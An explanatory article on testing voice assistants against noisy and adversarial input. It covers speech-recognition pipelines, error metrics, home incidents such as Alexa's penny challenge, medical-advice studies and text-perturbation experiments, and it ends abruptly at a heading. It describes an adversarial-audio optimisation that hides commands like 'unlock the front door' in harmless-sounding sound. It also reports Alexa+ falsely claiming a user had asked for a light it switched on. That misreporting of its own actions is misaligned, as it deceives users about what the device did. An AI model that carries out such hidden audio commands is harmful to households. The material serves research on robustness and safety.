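# Adversarial evaluation of voice assistants and the gap between test input and real-world speech

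## How a voice assistant works and what adversarial evaluation means

A voice assistant, such as Amazon's Alexa, Apple's Siri or the assistant in Google's home speakers, is a product that takes spoken requests and either answers aloud or carries out a task like setting a timer, playing a song or unlocking a door. Adversarial evaluation is the practice of testing a system on input that someone has altered or chosen to expose failures. It is relevant to voice assistants because researchers develop and test most dialogue models (programs that hold a conversation) on clean text or clean recordings, while people at home mumble, break off, correct themselves, have accents and talk over the television. An adversarial test can show that a model fails when the input gets messier. It is harder to establish how often the model would fail in someone's home, which depends partly on how the assistant works.

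### One request, from microphone to loudspeaker

Before a voice assistant can act on a request, it has to detect that someone is addressing it. A small program listens all the time for a wake word ("Alexa", "Hey Siri", "Hey Google") and ignores everything else. It can miss the word, so that nothing happens, or mistake a similar sound in a film for the word, so that the assistant treats the next line of dialogue as a request. The software also has to decide when the request is over. If someone saying "turn off the kitchen light in ten minutes" pauses after "kitchen light", the assistant may treat the pause as the end of the request and turn the light off immediately.

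The speech recogniser, usually called ASR (automatic speech recognition) in research, then turns the sound into text. *SoK* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020), a survey of attacks on such systems, sets out the usual steps. The recogniser picks out the stretches of audio that contain speech and filters out the high frequencies. It cuts what remains into overlapping frames, usually 20 milliseconds long, and reduces each frame to a few numbers. To do this, it measures the strength of each frequency, gives extra weight to the range between 100 hertz and 8 kilohertz, puts the result on a logarithmic scale because human hearing works roughly that way, and drops the detail that carries the least information. A neural network then gives every character a probability for every frame. Taking the most probable character in each frame can produce something like "llo-ockk" for "lock", since people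 stretch sounds and speak at different speeds, so a decoder searches for a probable sequence of words instead. The search takes shortcuts, so it is not guaranteed to find the best transcription.

The preference for probable words usually helps. But if someone says "turn off the kitchen light" near a running tap, the water can cover the weak hiss at the end of "off." "Turn on the kitchen light" is just as probable a sentence, so the preference doesn't help the assistant choose the right one.

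Next, the assistant works out what the user wants. Older assistants matched a sentence to one of a fixed list of intents, such as "switch off a device", then filled in details such as which device and when. Newer ones give the text to a large language model, which can choose the command and its settings and can also compose a reply word by word instead of picking a prepared one. This step can fail even when the transcript is perfect. The model may switch the light off immediately instead of in ten minutes, or fail to connect one sentence to the next. T3's *Google's latest round of updates just made Gemini easier to talk to* describes a fix for Google's assistant, which had sometimes failed to understand "turn them back on" after "turn off the living room lights".

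Finally, the assistant sends a command to the light and a sentence to a speech synthesiser. The sentence can be wrong about the command, because a language model can generate "I'll turn the light off in ten minutes" even if the command failed. The synthesiser can also introduce errors, such as garbling a name or making "fifteen" sound like "fifty".

### One model or a chain of them

The steps above describe a cascaded system, which transcribes speech, passes the text to a language model and then speaks the reply. A speech-to-speech model takes in audio and produces audio directly, without a separate transcription step.

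In a cascaded system, the language model receives only a transcript, so it loses whatever the transcript leaves out, such as tone, emphasis, and whether some of the words came from a television. Unless the designers also pass on the recogniser's confidence, the transcript doesn't show which words are likely to be wrong. The model can sometimes correct an error from context, since "turn of the kitchen light" has only one sensible reading. But if the recogniser transcribes "turn off the kitchen light" as "turn on the kitchen light", the model can't detect the error from the text, because both are plausible requests.

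A speech-to-speech model keeps the sound, so in principle it can tell a hesitation from the end of a request. It can still mishear "off". Features of the audio unrelated to the request, such as the speaker's accent or background music, can also change its answer, even when it has caught every word. Its errors are harder to trace than those of a cascaded system. When a cascaded system switches on the wrong light, a tester can read the transcript to see whether the recogniser or the language model went wrong. With a speech-to-speech model, the tester has a recording and an outcome. Some of these models also produce text alongside the audio, but that text is not guaranteed to match what the model acted on.

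### The products in late 2026

It would be useful to know which design people have at home, and the companies' own accounts mostly leave it open.

Amazon (2025) introduced Alexa+ in a post that it revised in July 2026, by which time all customers in the United States and Canada could use it and eight more countries had early access. Alexa+ is built on large language models, topped by what Amazon calls "experts", bundles of software and instructions that each handle one type of task, such as controlling a smart home or ordering food. Amazon's technical post from the launch adds that a routing system matches each request with a model, such as Amazon's Nova or Anthropic's Claude, and that the models can chain several calls to outside services, for example to book a table for lunch and then text a friend. Neither post describes how Alexa+ recognises speech.

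In June, Apple (2026) announced Siri AI, a Siri "rebuilt from the ground up", and its newsroom dates the release to 14 September. In a joint statement published by Google (2026) in January, the two companies said Apple's next models would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology". Gemini is Google's family of language models. Apple's technical overview describes five models "custom-built in collaboration with Google", and Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026) reports that Apple used Gemini in training them. The new Siri therefore seems to run on Apple models that draw heavily on Gemini, not on Gemini itself. The most powerful of the on-device models handles dictation and produces Siri's more expressive voices. DeepLearning.AI's *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* lists speech among both its inputs and its outputs, as a speech-to-speech assistant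 would need, but Apple's overview doesn't specify whether Siri uses the model that way or still passes a transcript along a chain. In October, Herrera (2026) reported in *Apple’s new home devices are a bet on its upgraded Siri* that the new Siri would come in beta to a new smart display and a new Apple TV, with the HomePod mini 2 speaker to follow in a later update.

Google is partway through replacing Google Assistant on speakers and displays. Google's *Gemini for Home* presented the new assistant as the successor, and Google opened it first to people in early access. According to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant*, the rollout goes by language and country, and switching changes the assistant for everyone in the household. Google will retire Google Assistant from speakers and displays on 2 August 2027, according to Infobae's *Google Assistant desaparecerá de los altavoces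 de Google en 2027* (2026). Grush (2026), in *I replaced Google Assistant with Gemini across my smart home*, counted about eight months left for owners to move. For now, "Google's home assistant" can mean either of two very different systems, and test results for one are weak evidence about the other.

These products now generate much of what they say in response to open questions. Herrera quotes an analyst, Anshel Sag, who observes that Siri used to hand off queries to ChatGPT or elsewhere and now answers them itself. For requests to devices, a language model can interpret free wording and phrase the confirmation, but the process still has to end in a fixed command that the light or the lock accepts.

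Letting users phrase commands freely has drawbacks. The Dutch site Android Planet, in *De Google Assistent verdwijnt nu echt van je Google-speaker*, judges that Gemini can get confused by different phrasings of a command, which was less of a problem with the old Assistant's pre-programmed commands, and that it responds more slowly to simple tasks. The site also reports that Google has begun to fix this, partly by having Gemini ask for clarification when it has not fully understood. Amazon's technical post concedes that language models often give different answers to the same question and sometimes "hallucinate" (produce false statements), which it considers tolerable in some chats but not when the model controls devices in a home. Amazon's remedy is grounding, which ties the answer to outside information. Its product page promises that Alexa+ understands people who are "speaking in half-formed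 thoughts", but gives no measurements to support this.

### Counting wrong words

The standard measure for the recogniser is word error rate, or WER. A tester lines up the transcript with what the person actually said, counts the words that the recogniser replaced ($S$), dropped ($D$) or added ($I$), and divides by the number of words spoken ($N$):

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Suppose a recogniser transcribes "Turn off the kitchen light in ten minutes" with "on" in place of "off". That is one substitution in eight words, so the word error rate is 12.5%. The rate would be the same if the only error were a dropped "the", even though that deletion leaves the meaning intact and the substitution reverses the request.

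An average word error rate also doesn't show how errors are spread across requests. In a test of 100 eight-word requests, a rate of 5% means 40 wrong words out of 800. That same 5% could come from one error in each of 40 requests, many of which would still work, or from five requests in which every word is wrong, perhaps all from one person with an accent the recogniser handles badly.

So a low word error rate means that a recogniser gets most words right, but it doesn't measure how often the assistant does what people asked. Other measures have gaps too. Apple assessed its new dictation system by having people compare its transcripts side by side with the old system's, on criteria that included whether the text captured the meaning and how it handled disfluencies such as "um" and restarts. The judges preferred the new system overall in 44.7% of comparisons and the old one in 17.6%. This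 is closer to what matters to users than counting words, but it only compares the new system with the old one, so a preferred transcript can still be wrong.

### Noise and attacks

Natural noise is the set of imperfections in input that arise without intent, such as recognition errors, hesitations, accents, background sound and interruptions. People cope with much of it. Abdullah and colleagues list some of the ways the brain follows speech in a noisy room, including visual cues, differences in pitch, context and memory. A smart speaker has only some of these.

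Malicious input comes from someone who wants the system to fail or to carry out their commands. In Abdullah and colleagues' example, the attacker changes a recording so that a person and a speech recogniser transcribe it differently. The person hears music, noise or an innocent sentence, while the assistant receives an instruction to make a bank transfer or open a smart lock.

A tester can't tell which of these it is from the sound alone. If a television presenter happens to say something close to "Alexa" and the speaker wakes up, that is natural noise, but identical audio would be malicious input if an advertiser had put it there on purpose. The two call for different reasoning. Natural noise occurs at some rate in ordinary life, so it makes sense to ask how common it is and how often it causes a failure. An attack happens when somebody has a motive, the skill and a way to get the sound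 into the room, and it may use a weakness that no ordinary user would ever stumble on.

### Three meanings of "adversarial evaluation"

In dialogue research, adversarial evaluation has also meant testing how well a classifier can tell a model's replies from human ones, rather than testing the model on difficult input. Kannan and Vinyals (2017), in *Adversarial Evaluation of Dialogue Models*, trained such a classifier on the theory that a better model's replies should be harder to identify. They tested it on Smart Reply, the Google feature that suggested short answers to emails. They took emails that the model had not trained on, kept the human reply for half of them, and used the model's reply for the other half. The classifier was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. It also detected two known faults in such models, a skewed distribution of reply lengths and overuse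 of stock phrases like "Thank you!". But it relied too much on length, giving long replies high scores even when they were incoherent, and the replies with rarer wording that it favoured weren't necessarily better. Kannan and Vinyals say they have no evidence that a model which fools the classifier would also do better with human judges. A more basic limit for voice assistants is that the method doesn't alter the input, so it can't show how a mumbled request affects the answer.

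The other two meanings both concern the input. In one, a tester takes requests with known correct outcomes and alters them all by the same rule, such as deleting a word, inserting an "um", or mixing in traffic noise at a set loudness. Running the same system on the same task with and without the change gives a matched comparison, so if performance drops, the tester knows what caused it. The response should change if the edit changes the meaning, and otherwise stay the same. Changing it needlessly is called over-sensitivity, and failing to change it when needed is called over-stability. The weakness of this method is that the rule may not reflect real speech or real recognition errors. Deleting words at random is easy to program, for example, but recognisers don't drop words at random. A large effect from an edit that rarely occurs in speech also matters less than a small effect from a common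 one.

The remaining approach is to search. Here the tester doesn't decide in advance what the difficulty is, and instead keeps changing the input until the system fails. Abdullah and colleagues describe the loop for speech: play the recording to the recogniser, compare the output with the transcript the attacker wants, let an algorithm adjust the recording slightly, and repeat until the two agree. In symbols, the attacker looks for a change $\delta$ to the recording $x$ that solves

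$$\min_{\delta}\; l\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big) + c\,\lVert\delta\rVert$$

where $f$ is the recogniser, $y$ the wanted transcript (say, "unlock the front door"), and $l$ a measure of how far the output still is from it. The second term penalises large changes, so that the recording goes on sounding harmless, and $c$ sets how heavily. An attacker who would settle for any wrong transcript pushes the output away from the correct one instead. The quickest methods need the recogniser's internals, to calculate which tiny adjustment helps most, though an attacker can also estimate this from repeated trials. Searching doesn't have to be hostile, either. A tester could search among ordinary phrasings or household noises for the ones that do most damage.

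A successful search proves that a failing input exists, but not how rare such inputs are, because the algorithm may have passed over thousands of harmless ones first. The result may not apply to other systems either. Abdullah and colleagues found that inputs optimised in this way against one recogniser almost never worked on a second, even when the two shared their design, training data, settings and random starting point. Attacks on the fixed signal processing that comes before the neural network depend less on the particular model. For optimised inputs, though, a failure in a research recogniser is weak evidence that Alexa would fail too, until someone tests the sound on Alexa itself.

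## Reported failures and the harm a spoken answer can do

Unlike laboratory attacks, failures that people report from their homes involve the actual product, but usually nobody kept the recording or tried the request again, so identifying the component that failed takes some guesswork. These reports show why a wrong answer can do more harm from a loudspeaker than in a text demonstration. The listener usually gets one answer and no sources, may be a child or someone in an emergency, and may find that the assistant has already acted on something it misheard.

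### One answer, with nothing around it

In late December 2021, a ten-year-old girl asked her family's Echo, Amazon's smart speaker, for a challenge. She had been doing physical challenges for fun, some of them from a PE teacher on YouTube. According to Mediaite's *Amazon Hastily Reprograms Alexa After Device Tries to Electrocute 10-Year-Old Girl*, the Echo began its reply with "Here's something I found on the web", then told her to plug a phone charger halfway into a wall outlet and touch a penny to the exposed prongs. Her mother overheard and yelled "No, Alexa, no!"

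SiliconANGLE's *Amazon releases update after Alexa issues dangerous ‘challenge’ to child* (2021) notes that the instruction reportedly came from an online article warning about such challenges. The recogniser apparently worked, and the search found a page on roughly the right topic. The error was in retrieval, where the software took the instruction from the page and left out the warning. Someone searching on a phone would probably have seen a headline and some other results, while the girl heard one sentence in a familiar voice. Amazon said it corrected the problem as soon as it knew, according to Ahmed's *Alexa told 10-year-old to put penny in a plug socket* (2021).

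Missing context also explains an older and nastier case. *'Kill your foster parents'* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report, describes how Amazon let its customers talk to experimental chatbots that university teams had built for a contest called the Alexa Prize. Customers could reach one by saying "let's chat". In 2017 one customer heard "Kill your foster parents" and wrote a review calling the situation "a whole new level of creepy". People familiar with Amazon's investigation told Reuters that the bot had quoted a Reddit post without context. On a screen, under a Reddit username, the words would still have been unpleasant, but the customer could have recognised them as a stranger's comment.

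If that account is right, this was another retrieval error. But in Vice's *Amazon's Alexa told someone to kill your foster parents*, an Amazon spokesperson suggests that a bot might "accidentally ingest or learn from" material on the internet during training, which would make it a generation error. The difference matters because a team can stop retrieving from Reddit in an afternoon, but removing what a model has learned from its training data is much harder.

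Filters didn't solve the problem. During the 2017 contest, a team from Heriot-Watt University found that its bot gave nasty replies after training on Reddit comments, so the team added guardrails to steer it away from risky subjects. The bot still recited Wikipedia's entry on masturbation to a customer. Another bot described sex using words such as "deeper", which a list of banned words would miss because they are harmless on their own.

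### A child's story and commands nobody gave

Alexa+ composes much more of what it says, and some of its reported errors involve several components at once. In February 2026, Christine Hosterman wrote on Facebook that Alexa had interrupted a story her four-year-old daughter was telling it. NDTV's *I'd Love To See What You're Wearing* quotes the device as saying, "Hold that thought, I'd love to see what you're wearing." When the girl answered that she was wearing a skirt, it replied, "Let me take a look at your skirt".

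Amazon said that Alexa had misunderstood a request and tried to launch a feature that describes what the camera sees. A safeguard disables this feature when a child profile is in use, so the camera never turned on. On this account, Alexa mistook part of a story for a request, though the speech recogniser may have caught every word. The safeguard blocked the feature, but Alexa still announced it, and the announcement frightened the mother. Amazon says it has changed the response so that, with a child profile, Alexa will only say that the feature isn't available.

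A technology expert quoted by NDTV suspected that a human had taken over the conversation, which Amazon called "functionally impossible". According to Daily Dot's *Mom Tosses Amazon Alexa After It Made A 'Scary' Request*, Hosterman also said that when she later turned the device back on, the saved conversation had an added line about pants. Amazon's account is more plausible because the odd sentences fit a camera feature starting at the wrong moment, but outsiders can't check it without Amazon's logs.

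Asking the assistant what happened doesn't help much, because its explanation is also generated text. Android Authority's *Alexa Plus attempts to gaslight user* relates a Reddit user's account of a light that Alexa+ switched on unprompted. When the user asked why, Alexa+ replied that the user had requested it at 8:38 p.m., but it also reported no such command in its routine logs. Switching on the light was an error of action, or possibly a false trigger from some other sound, and the explanation was an error of generation. A text demonstration would have produced only the mistaken explanation, without switching on a light in someone's room.

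A mishearing can also undo something the user wanted. By default, Alexa+ keeps listening for a few seconds after it answers so that people can ask a follow-up question without repeating the wake word. *Alexa+ và bước tiến AI của Amazon*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Hà Tĩnh, describes a case in which Alexa+ deleted a cooking timer after mistaking a conversation between the user and a relative for a command. The article doesn't name the household or the tester, so this is weak evidence, but it is plausible because the extra listening time also picks up more speech meant for someone else. A deleted timer might spoil dinner, and because Alexa+ can order food, the same kind of mistake could also cost the user money.

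### Complaints and praise in 2026

BGR's *4 Of The Weirdest Alexa Habits Users Have Encountered* (June 2026) collects Reddit complaints about Alexa+. One user asked for the address of the local post office and got the address of a law firm in the next town. This looks like a retrieval error, though a language model could also have made the wrong connection while composing the answer. The user could reproduce the error, which rules out a passing glitch and makes this better evidence than most complaints.

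Another user asked Alexa+ to "turn off this light in 10 minutes", and it kept creating and confirming a one-time routine without ever scheduling the light. This is an action error, and because the confirmation sounds like success, the user only finds out ten minutes later. The same user has to repeat the command to turn off the lights in the morning before it registers. The cause could be speech recognition or the connection to the lights, which can't be determined from the complaint alone.

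McNeal (2026), in *Amazon Alexa won't stop saying 'lalala' and users are creeped out*, describes reports from September and early October of Alexa repeating the syllable "la" for several minutes. Schwuchow (2026), in *Amazon Alexa+ und der seltsame „lalala“-Bug*, identifies the assistant as Alexa+ and reports that it sometimes sings and that Amazon knows of the bug. The fault is clearly on the output side, but either the language model or the speech synthesiser could get stuck like this.

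Báo Hà Tĩnh calls Alexa+ a leap forward and praises how it handled a request for a vegetarian moussaka with plenty of tomato sauce and a cheese topping. The same article reports that Alexa+ read the dashes in a recipe as minus signs, giving "minus 500 grams of potatoes", and that it said Lake Neufeld in Austria was a few metres deep when it is 24 metres deep, perhaps through confusion with the shallower Lake Neusiedl nearby. The recipe error is obvious, but someone who doesn't know the lake has no reason to doubt the stated depth.

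*Ich habe Alexa+ getestet und nach einer Woche entnervt wieder abgeschaltet* ("I tested Alexa+ and switched it off in exasperation after a week") is a 2026 mobiFlip column. The columnist had used the old Alexa for years to control lights, timers, alarms, shopping lists and the radio. He thinks Amazon has made Alexa smarter at the expense of what used to work well, and he suspects many people bought it for those jobs.

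These verdicts are compatible. Alexa+ may well be better at recipes with four conditions and worse at controlling lamps, and Android Planet made a similar complaint about Gemini and simple commands. The overall effect on a household depends on how often it makes each kind of request. If nine requests in ten are for lights and timers, a small loss of reliability there can outweigh a large gain elsewhere.

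Complaints are a poor basis for ranking the products. The new Siri has only been out since September 2026, so home users have had far less time to find faults in it than in Alexa+. Google's home assistant failed to understand the command "turn them back on". McNeal also mentions that Gemini was refusing to answer questions on Android Auto in late September, but that is the car version.

### People who acted on the answers

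All these cases are known only because somebody noticed them. In *Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants for Medical Information*, Bickmore, Trinh and colleagues (2018) instead tested 54 people in a laboratory between December 2017 and February 2018. Each participant used Siri on an iPad, Alexa on an Echo Dot and Google Assistant on a Home Mini. With each assistant, they tried to solve two medication problems and one emergency, drawn at random from 13 written scenarios. They read the scenario, gave it back, and questioned the assistant in their own words for up to five minutes. Then they reported what they would do, and a physician and a pharmacist rated the worst harm that the action could cause.

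Participants reached a decision in only 168 of 394 tasks (43%), even though they typically made five attempts. Nobody was actually in danger, but 49 of those decisions (29%) could have caused some harm if acted on, including 27 (16%) that could have caused death. As a share of all tasks, the figures are 12% and 7%.

Siri accounted for most of the harmful decisions, even though it usually displayed a list of web pages and participants trusted it for that reason. The breakdown below, partly calculated from the percentages in the paper, suggests an explanation.

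| Assistant | Tasks | Decisions reached | Potentially harmful | Share of tasks | Share of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa | 136 | 11 | 2 | 1% | 18% |
| Google Assistant | 129 | 57 | 20 | 16% | 35% |
| Siri | 129 | 100 | 27 | 21% | 27% |

Alexa did little harm mainly because it seldom gave people anything to act on. Siri did more harm because it led people to a decision more often. Decisions made with Siri were no more likely to be harmful than those made with Google Assistant, and the difference between the two could be chance. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that showing sources is enough to make an assistant safe. It also suggests that a newer assistant that answers nearly every question can cause more total harm than one that usually fails to answer, even if each of its answers is more reliable.

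The transcripts show how an early error can affect later turns. In one scenario, an elderly man grabbed his chest and fell down. When the participant described this to Siri, it transcribed the description as "I saw a guy Watertown in old is Jensen found out" and searched the web for that. The participant then simplified the question to what to do "if a guy falls down", which Siri transcribed correctly. But the new question didn't mention the man's chest, so the results were about falls, and the participant planned to keep him still and apply pressure to any bleeding. A test that scored each turn separately would have counted the second turn as a success.

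In another case, a participant who was supposedly taking the opioid OxyContin asked how many drinks they could have that night. Instead of answering, Siri set an alarm labelled "chronic back pain" for ten o'clock, which the participant took as advice that it was fine to drink until ten. Bickmore and colleagues analysed 44 of the harmful cases and blamed the assistant alone in 13, the user alone in 20, and both in 11. Yet in 24 of the 44, the participant had begun with a complete and correct question.

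This study tested products from 2018, which mostly read out or displayed what they found on the web, in deliberately hard scenarios. But the test was too easy in one respect, because it included only native English speakers. It excluded non-native speakers because the assistants had failed to recognise most of what they said in a pilot.

Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary (2021), in *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants*, looked at whether people can tell when to ignore a voice assistant's advice. Their 32 participants each read four medication questions to a simulated assistant, controlled by a researcher, that gave only harmful advice. Before giving the advice, the assistant repeated the question either correctly or in a garbled version based on Siri's actual mistakes. Participants chose to follow the advice in 54 of 128 trials, 33 of the 64 with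 a correct repetition and 21 of the 64 with a garbled one. The evidence for that difference is modest, since it seems to pass the usual significance threshold only in a one-sided test. But it makes sense that hearing their question repeated correctly would make people trust the answer, which is a problem when the assistant recognises the question but gives the wrong advice.

A spoken disclaimer had a clearer effect. Participants said they would contact a health professional in 19 of 64 trials with the disclaimer, compared with 4 of 64 without it, though several found the disclaimer redundant or confusing.

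For *Quality of Layperson CPR Instructions From Artificial Intelligence Voice Assistants* (2023), Murk, Goralnick and colleagues asked four assistants eight questions each about cardiopulmonary resuscitation in February 2023 and rated the replies. Only 9 of the 32 replies suggested calling emergency services, and only 4 gave spoken instructions, which someone doing chest compressions needs because both hands are busy. The researchers checked that the assistants had transcribed the questions correctly, so recognition errors didn't cause these failures. ChatGPT, given the same questions in text, provided relevant information every time and instructions for six of the eight, an early sign that language models would reduce this kind of failure.

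Kaitiaki's *‘Siri, should I take this pill?’* (2026) describes a 2022 test in New Zealand in which recognition was the main obstacle. None of the three assistants recognised "warfarin", a common blood thinner, so the researchers had to say "blood thinners" instead. Siri understood and answered 48 of the 50 questions, Google Assistant 43 and Alexa 21, and the answers were generally accurate. In *Voice Assistants as Consultants for Male Patients with Sexual Dysfunction* (2023), by contrast, the researchers rated 57 of 105 answers as low quality. The two studies' topics and scoring differ too much to say which result is more typical.

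For current language models, the closest evidence on medical advice comes from typed chatbots. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), a physician-led team asked four chatbots 222 patient-posed questions and judged between 5% and 13% of the answers unsafe, depending on the chatbot. HealthDay's *Study finds AI chatbots can give misleading health advice* (2026) reports that about 20% of answers were "highly problematic" in a test focused on topics prone to misinformation. Neither figure is comparable to Bickmore's 29%, which measures what people decided to do after a spoken exchange. Whether an answer does harm also depends on how people receive it, since a reader may ignore unsafe advice and a listener may hear only part of a safe answer.

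### From a case to a rate

A single well-documented incident shows that a failure can happen, and sometimes that a particular safeguard didn't prevent it, but it doesn't show how often the failure happens. When Reuters asked about the abusive chatbots, Amazon replied that such instances were "quite rare", given that millions of customers had used the bots. Three of the bots had held 1.7 million conversations between August and November 2018. If one conversation in 100,000 went badly wrong, there would have been 17 incidents, and at one in a million, about two. The few cases that reached the press are compatible with either rate, and with much higher ones, since most people who hear something strange from a speaker don't report it to a journalist.

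Publicly reported failures aren't a fair sample. A threat or an electrical hazard makes news, while a wrong lake depth usually passes unnoticed because the listener believes it. Repeated press coverage adds little evidence, because the outlets that covered the penny challenge were all retelling one mother's account. Calculating a failure rate requires counting the requests that went well too, so recordings of ordinary use are more informative on this point than any number of complaints. Bickmore and colleagues did count all 394 tasks, but their rate applies to scenarios they wrote to be difficult, not to the mix of questions people ask at home.

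## Experiments that alter the text a dialogue model reads

In a text experiment, a researcher edits a written conversation and compares the model's replies to the original and edited versions. This matched comparison is easy to make with text but rarely possible with reports from people's homes.

In *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, Niu and Bansal (2018) applied this method to models that compose replies for a practical purpose, and gave voice assistants as a reason for doing so. They named Alexa, Siri and Google Home as products that depend on generated dialogue, and hoped that adversarial evaluation would show how a model copes with the natural and malicious noise in real input. They also warned that a small mistake early in a conversation can grow into a bigger misunderstanding, as happened when Siri misheard the description of the man who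 grabbed his chest. But their experiments didn't include any of those products or any speech.

### Seven edits to a support chat

The main experiments used the Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus, a million two-person conversations from chat logs in which users of Ubuntu, a Linux operating system, helped each other with technical problems. Niu and Bansal tested two models that read the conversation so far and write the next message. VHRED is a recurrent neural network that condenses each message, then the sequence of messages, and writes its reply word by word. Reranking-RL also used reinforcement learning to avoid dull replies. The more likely the same reply would have been after a different, randomly chosen conversation, the lower the reward.

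Five of the edits should preserve the meaning, so a model is over-sensitive if its replies get worse. One edit swaps neighbouring words, at most one pair for every four words. Another drops up to eight common words per turn. A third replaces words and phrases with paraphrases from a database. These replacements ignore context, so a fourth edit uses a neural network to rephrase the whole sentence. The fifth inserts grammar errors, mostly ones that editors had corrected in journal articles.

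The other two edits test for over-stability by changing the meaning. One negates the first verb in each message, and the other replaces a verb, adjective or adverb with its opposite.

Niu and Bansal scored each reply by the technical terms it shared with the message that a human had actually written next. A program extracts "activities" (verbs like "download") and "entities" (nouns like "root") from both messages. If $P$ is the share of the model's terms that also occur in the human message, and $R$ is the share of the human's terms that the model produced, the score is

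$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

which the table gives on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column compares VHRED's replies to the original and the edited chats. It represents each reply by the average of its word vectors (lists of numbers that place related words near each other), and a value of 1 means no difference.

| Edit | Example | Activity F1 | Entity F1 | Similarity of replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
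| None | | 5.94 | 3.52 | |
| Swapped words | "I don't want you to go" → "I don't want to you go" | 6.10 | 3.42 | 0.71 |
| Dropped common words | "Ben ate the carrot" → "Ben ate carrot" | 5.49 | 3.44 | 0.50 |
| Paraphrases from a database | "She bought a bike" → "She purchased a bicycle" | 5.38 | 3.18 | 0.58 |
| Generated paraphrase | "How old are you" → "What's your age" | 4.25 | 2.48 | 0.40 |
| Grammar errors | "how to install it" → "how to installs it" | 5.60 | 3.09 | 0.58 |
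| Negation | "I want some coffee" → "I don't want some coffee" | 6.06 | 3.42 | 0.69 |
| Antonym | "You need to install Ubuntu" → "You need to uninstall Ubuntu" | 5.85 | 3.56 | 0.66 |

Niu and Bansal concluded that VHRED was over-sensitive to every meaning-preserving edit except the word swap, since each of the others significantly lowered at least one score. They also concluded that it was over-stable, because neither negation nor antonyms changed the scores significantly. A lower score would have been better for those two edits, because a reply that suits a request for coffee is wrong once the speaker says they don't want coffee. Reranking-RL showed a similar pattern. Its scores fell from 5.67 and 3.73 to 4.47 and 2.63 after generated paraphrase, but barely changed after negation, at 5.61 and 3.79.

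### What a score of six out of 100 can show

These scores are very low even on unedited text. The best earlier result Niu and Bansal cite was 4.63 and 2.53, so the low scores aren't due to their picking a weak model. They are low partly because a support question has many good answers, and the score only credits the terms that one particular person used. Still, the model produces the expected terms so rarely that editing the text can't lower its scores by much.

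This matters most for negation. In one of Niu and Bansal's examples, someone suggests reinstalling GRUB, the program that starts the operating system. VHRED replies that it has a Windows XP partition and wants to install Ubuntu on it. When the suggestion is changed to "don't reinstall", VHRED gives an identical reply. It ignored the negation, but its reply also had little to do with the rest of the message.

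Replies can also change while their average score stays the same. The similarity between VHRED's replies before and after negation was 0.69, compared with 0.71 for the harmless swap of two words, so the replies changed about as much in both cases. This is a fault, because a good model's replies would change much more when the meaning is reversed, but it is a different fault from giving the same reply regardless of the input.

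Niu and Bansal also argue for over-stability on the grounds that the negated conversations were themselves 0.96 similar to the originals, and that the negation therefore changed little for the model. I don't think the similarity measure can support this.

 

Adding a single "not" barely changes an average over a whole message. Word order doesn't affect the average at all, so the swapped conversations scored 1.00.

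Generated paraphrases had the biggest effect in the table, cutting both scores by more than a quarter. But some of these paraphrases lost information. "Download latest compat-wireless and compile" became "download latest and compile", without the package name, and "just wondering how it runs" became "he was just wondering how he works". Human raters gave the paraphrases an average of 3.26 out of 5. A person trying to help would also have done worse with some of them, so not all of the drop is over-sensitivity. The database paraphrases are probably a fairer test, and they lowered the scores by about a tenth.

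### When a different reply is not a wrong one

In *Ethical Challenges in Data-Driven Dialogue Systems* (2017), Henderson, Sinha and colleagues tested two models, one trained on Reddit discussions of films and the other on Reddit discussions of politics. They took 20 sentences for each model and made 1,000 versions of each sentence with a single character removed, replaced or inserted, plus six paraphrases. The models were a variant of VHRED that retrieves an existing reply instead of composing one, so the results are only indirect evidence about generative dialogue models.

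On the film data, the sentences with a changed character had a similarity of 0.93 to the originals, but the model's replies to the two versions had a similarity of only 0.67. When the input was "Inside Out is really funny", the model replied that the film was hilarious, but when "Inside" was misspelled as "Insde", it replied that it hadn't really found the film funny. Paraphrases had a similar effect, though one of the published examples also changes "Mad Max" to "Max Mad", so it is hard to tell which change affected the reply.

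One missing letter changes which opinion of *Inside Out* the user hears. That is a fault even though neither opinion is incorrect, and a similarity score can't distinguish it from two wordings of the same good answer. Henderson and colleagues acknowledged that there was no settled definition of an adversarial example for generated dialogue, which has no accuracy to measure.

Requests to set an alarm or check the weather don't have this problem, because they have a correct interpretation. In *Improving Robustness of Task Oriented Dialog Systems* (2019), Einolghozati, Mohit and colleagues at Facebook trained a model to identify the intent of such requests and label their details, like the time or the city. The model got the intent and all the details right in 87.1% of the original test requests. The team paraphrased the requests by translating them into Czech or Spanish and back, or by passing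 them through a network that reproduces a sentence with some random variation.

Annotators then labeled each paraphrase from scratch. This was better than assuming that the meaning hadn't changed, because "cancel the alarm" and "pause the alarm" can be mistaken for paraphrases but require different actions. Annotators also discarded sentences that no longer made sense.

The model scored 29.2% on the resulting test set. The team had kept only paraphrases that changed the model's predicted intent, so this score doesn't measure how often the model fails on paraphrases in general. It does show that ordinary rewording can cause errors. For example, the model handled "When is dusk" correctly but not "When is the sunset". Combining five copies of the model, trained from different random starting points, raised the score only to 31.2%, so the errors were not due only to one copy's starting point.

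Average accuracy can also conceal inconsistency. A model that gets 60% of requests right in each of two wordings might be right about the same requests both times, or succeed with both wordings in as few as 20% of cases. Cho, Sankar and colleagues (2021), in *Know Thy Strengths*, therefore counted only the cases in which a model was right both times:

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{correct on } x_i \text{ and on } \tilde{x}_i\big]$$

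Here $x_i$ is the original conversation, $\tilde{x}_i$ is the edited one, and the bracket is 1 if both predictions are correct and 0 otherwise. The models had to track what the user wanted, such as a train from Cambridge on Tuesday.

TripPy, a model that mostly copies details from the conversation, was correct on 62.3% of the original turns, compared with 52.5% for BART-DST, which generates the record as text. But TripPy was correct on both the original turn and a heavily reworded version in only 36.2% of cases, compared with 43.0% for BART-DST. BART-DST therefore kept about four-fifths of its correct answers, and TripPy less than three-fifths. BART-DST also did better when users corrected themselves, as in "leave from London no I meant Cambridge", while TripPy did better with unfamiliar names.

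### Words that made no difference

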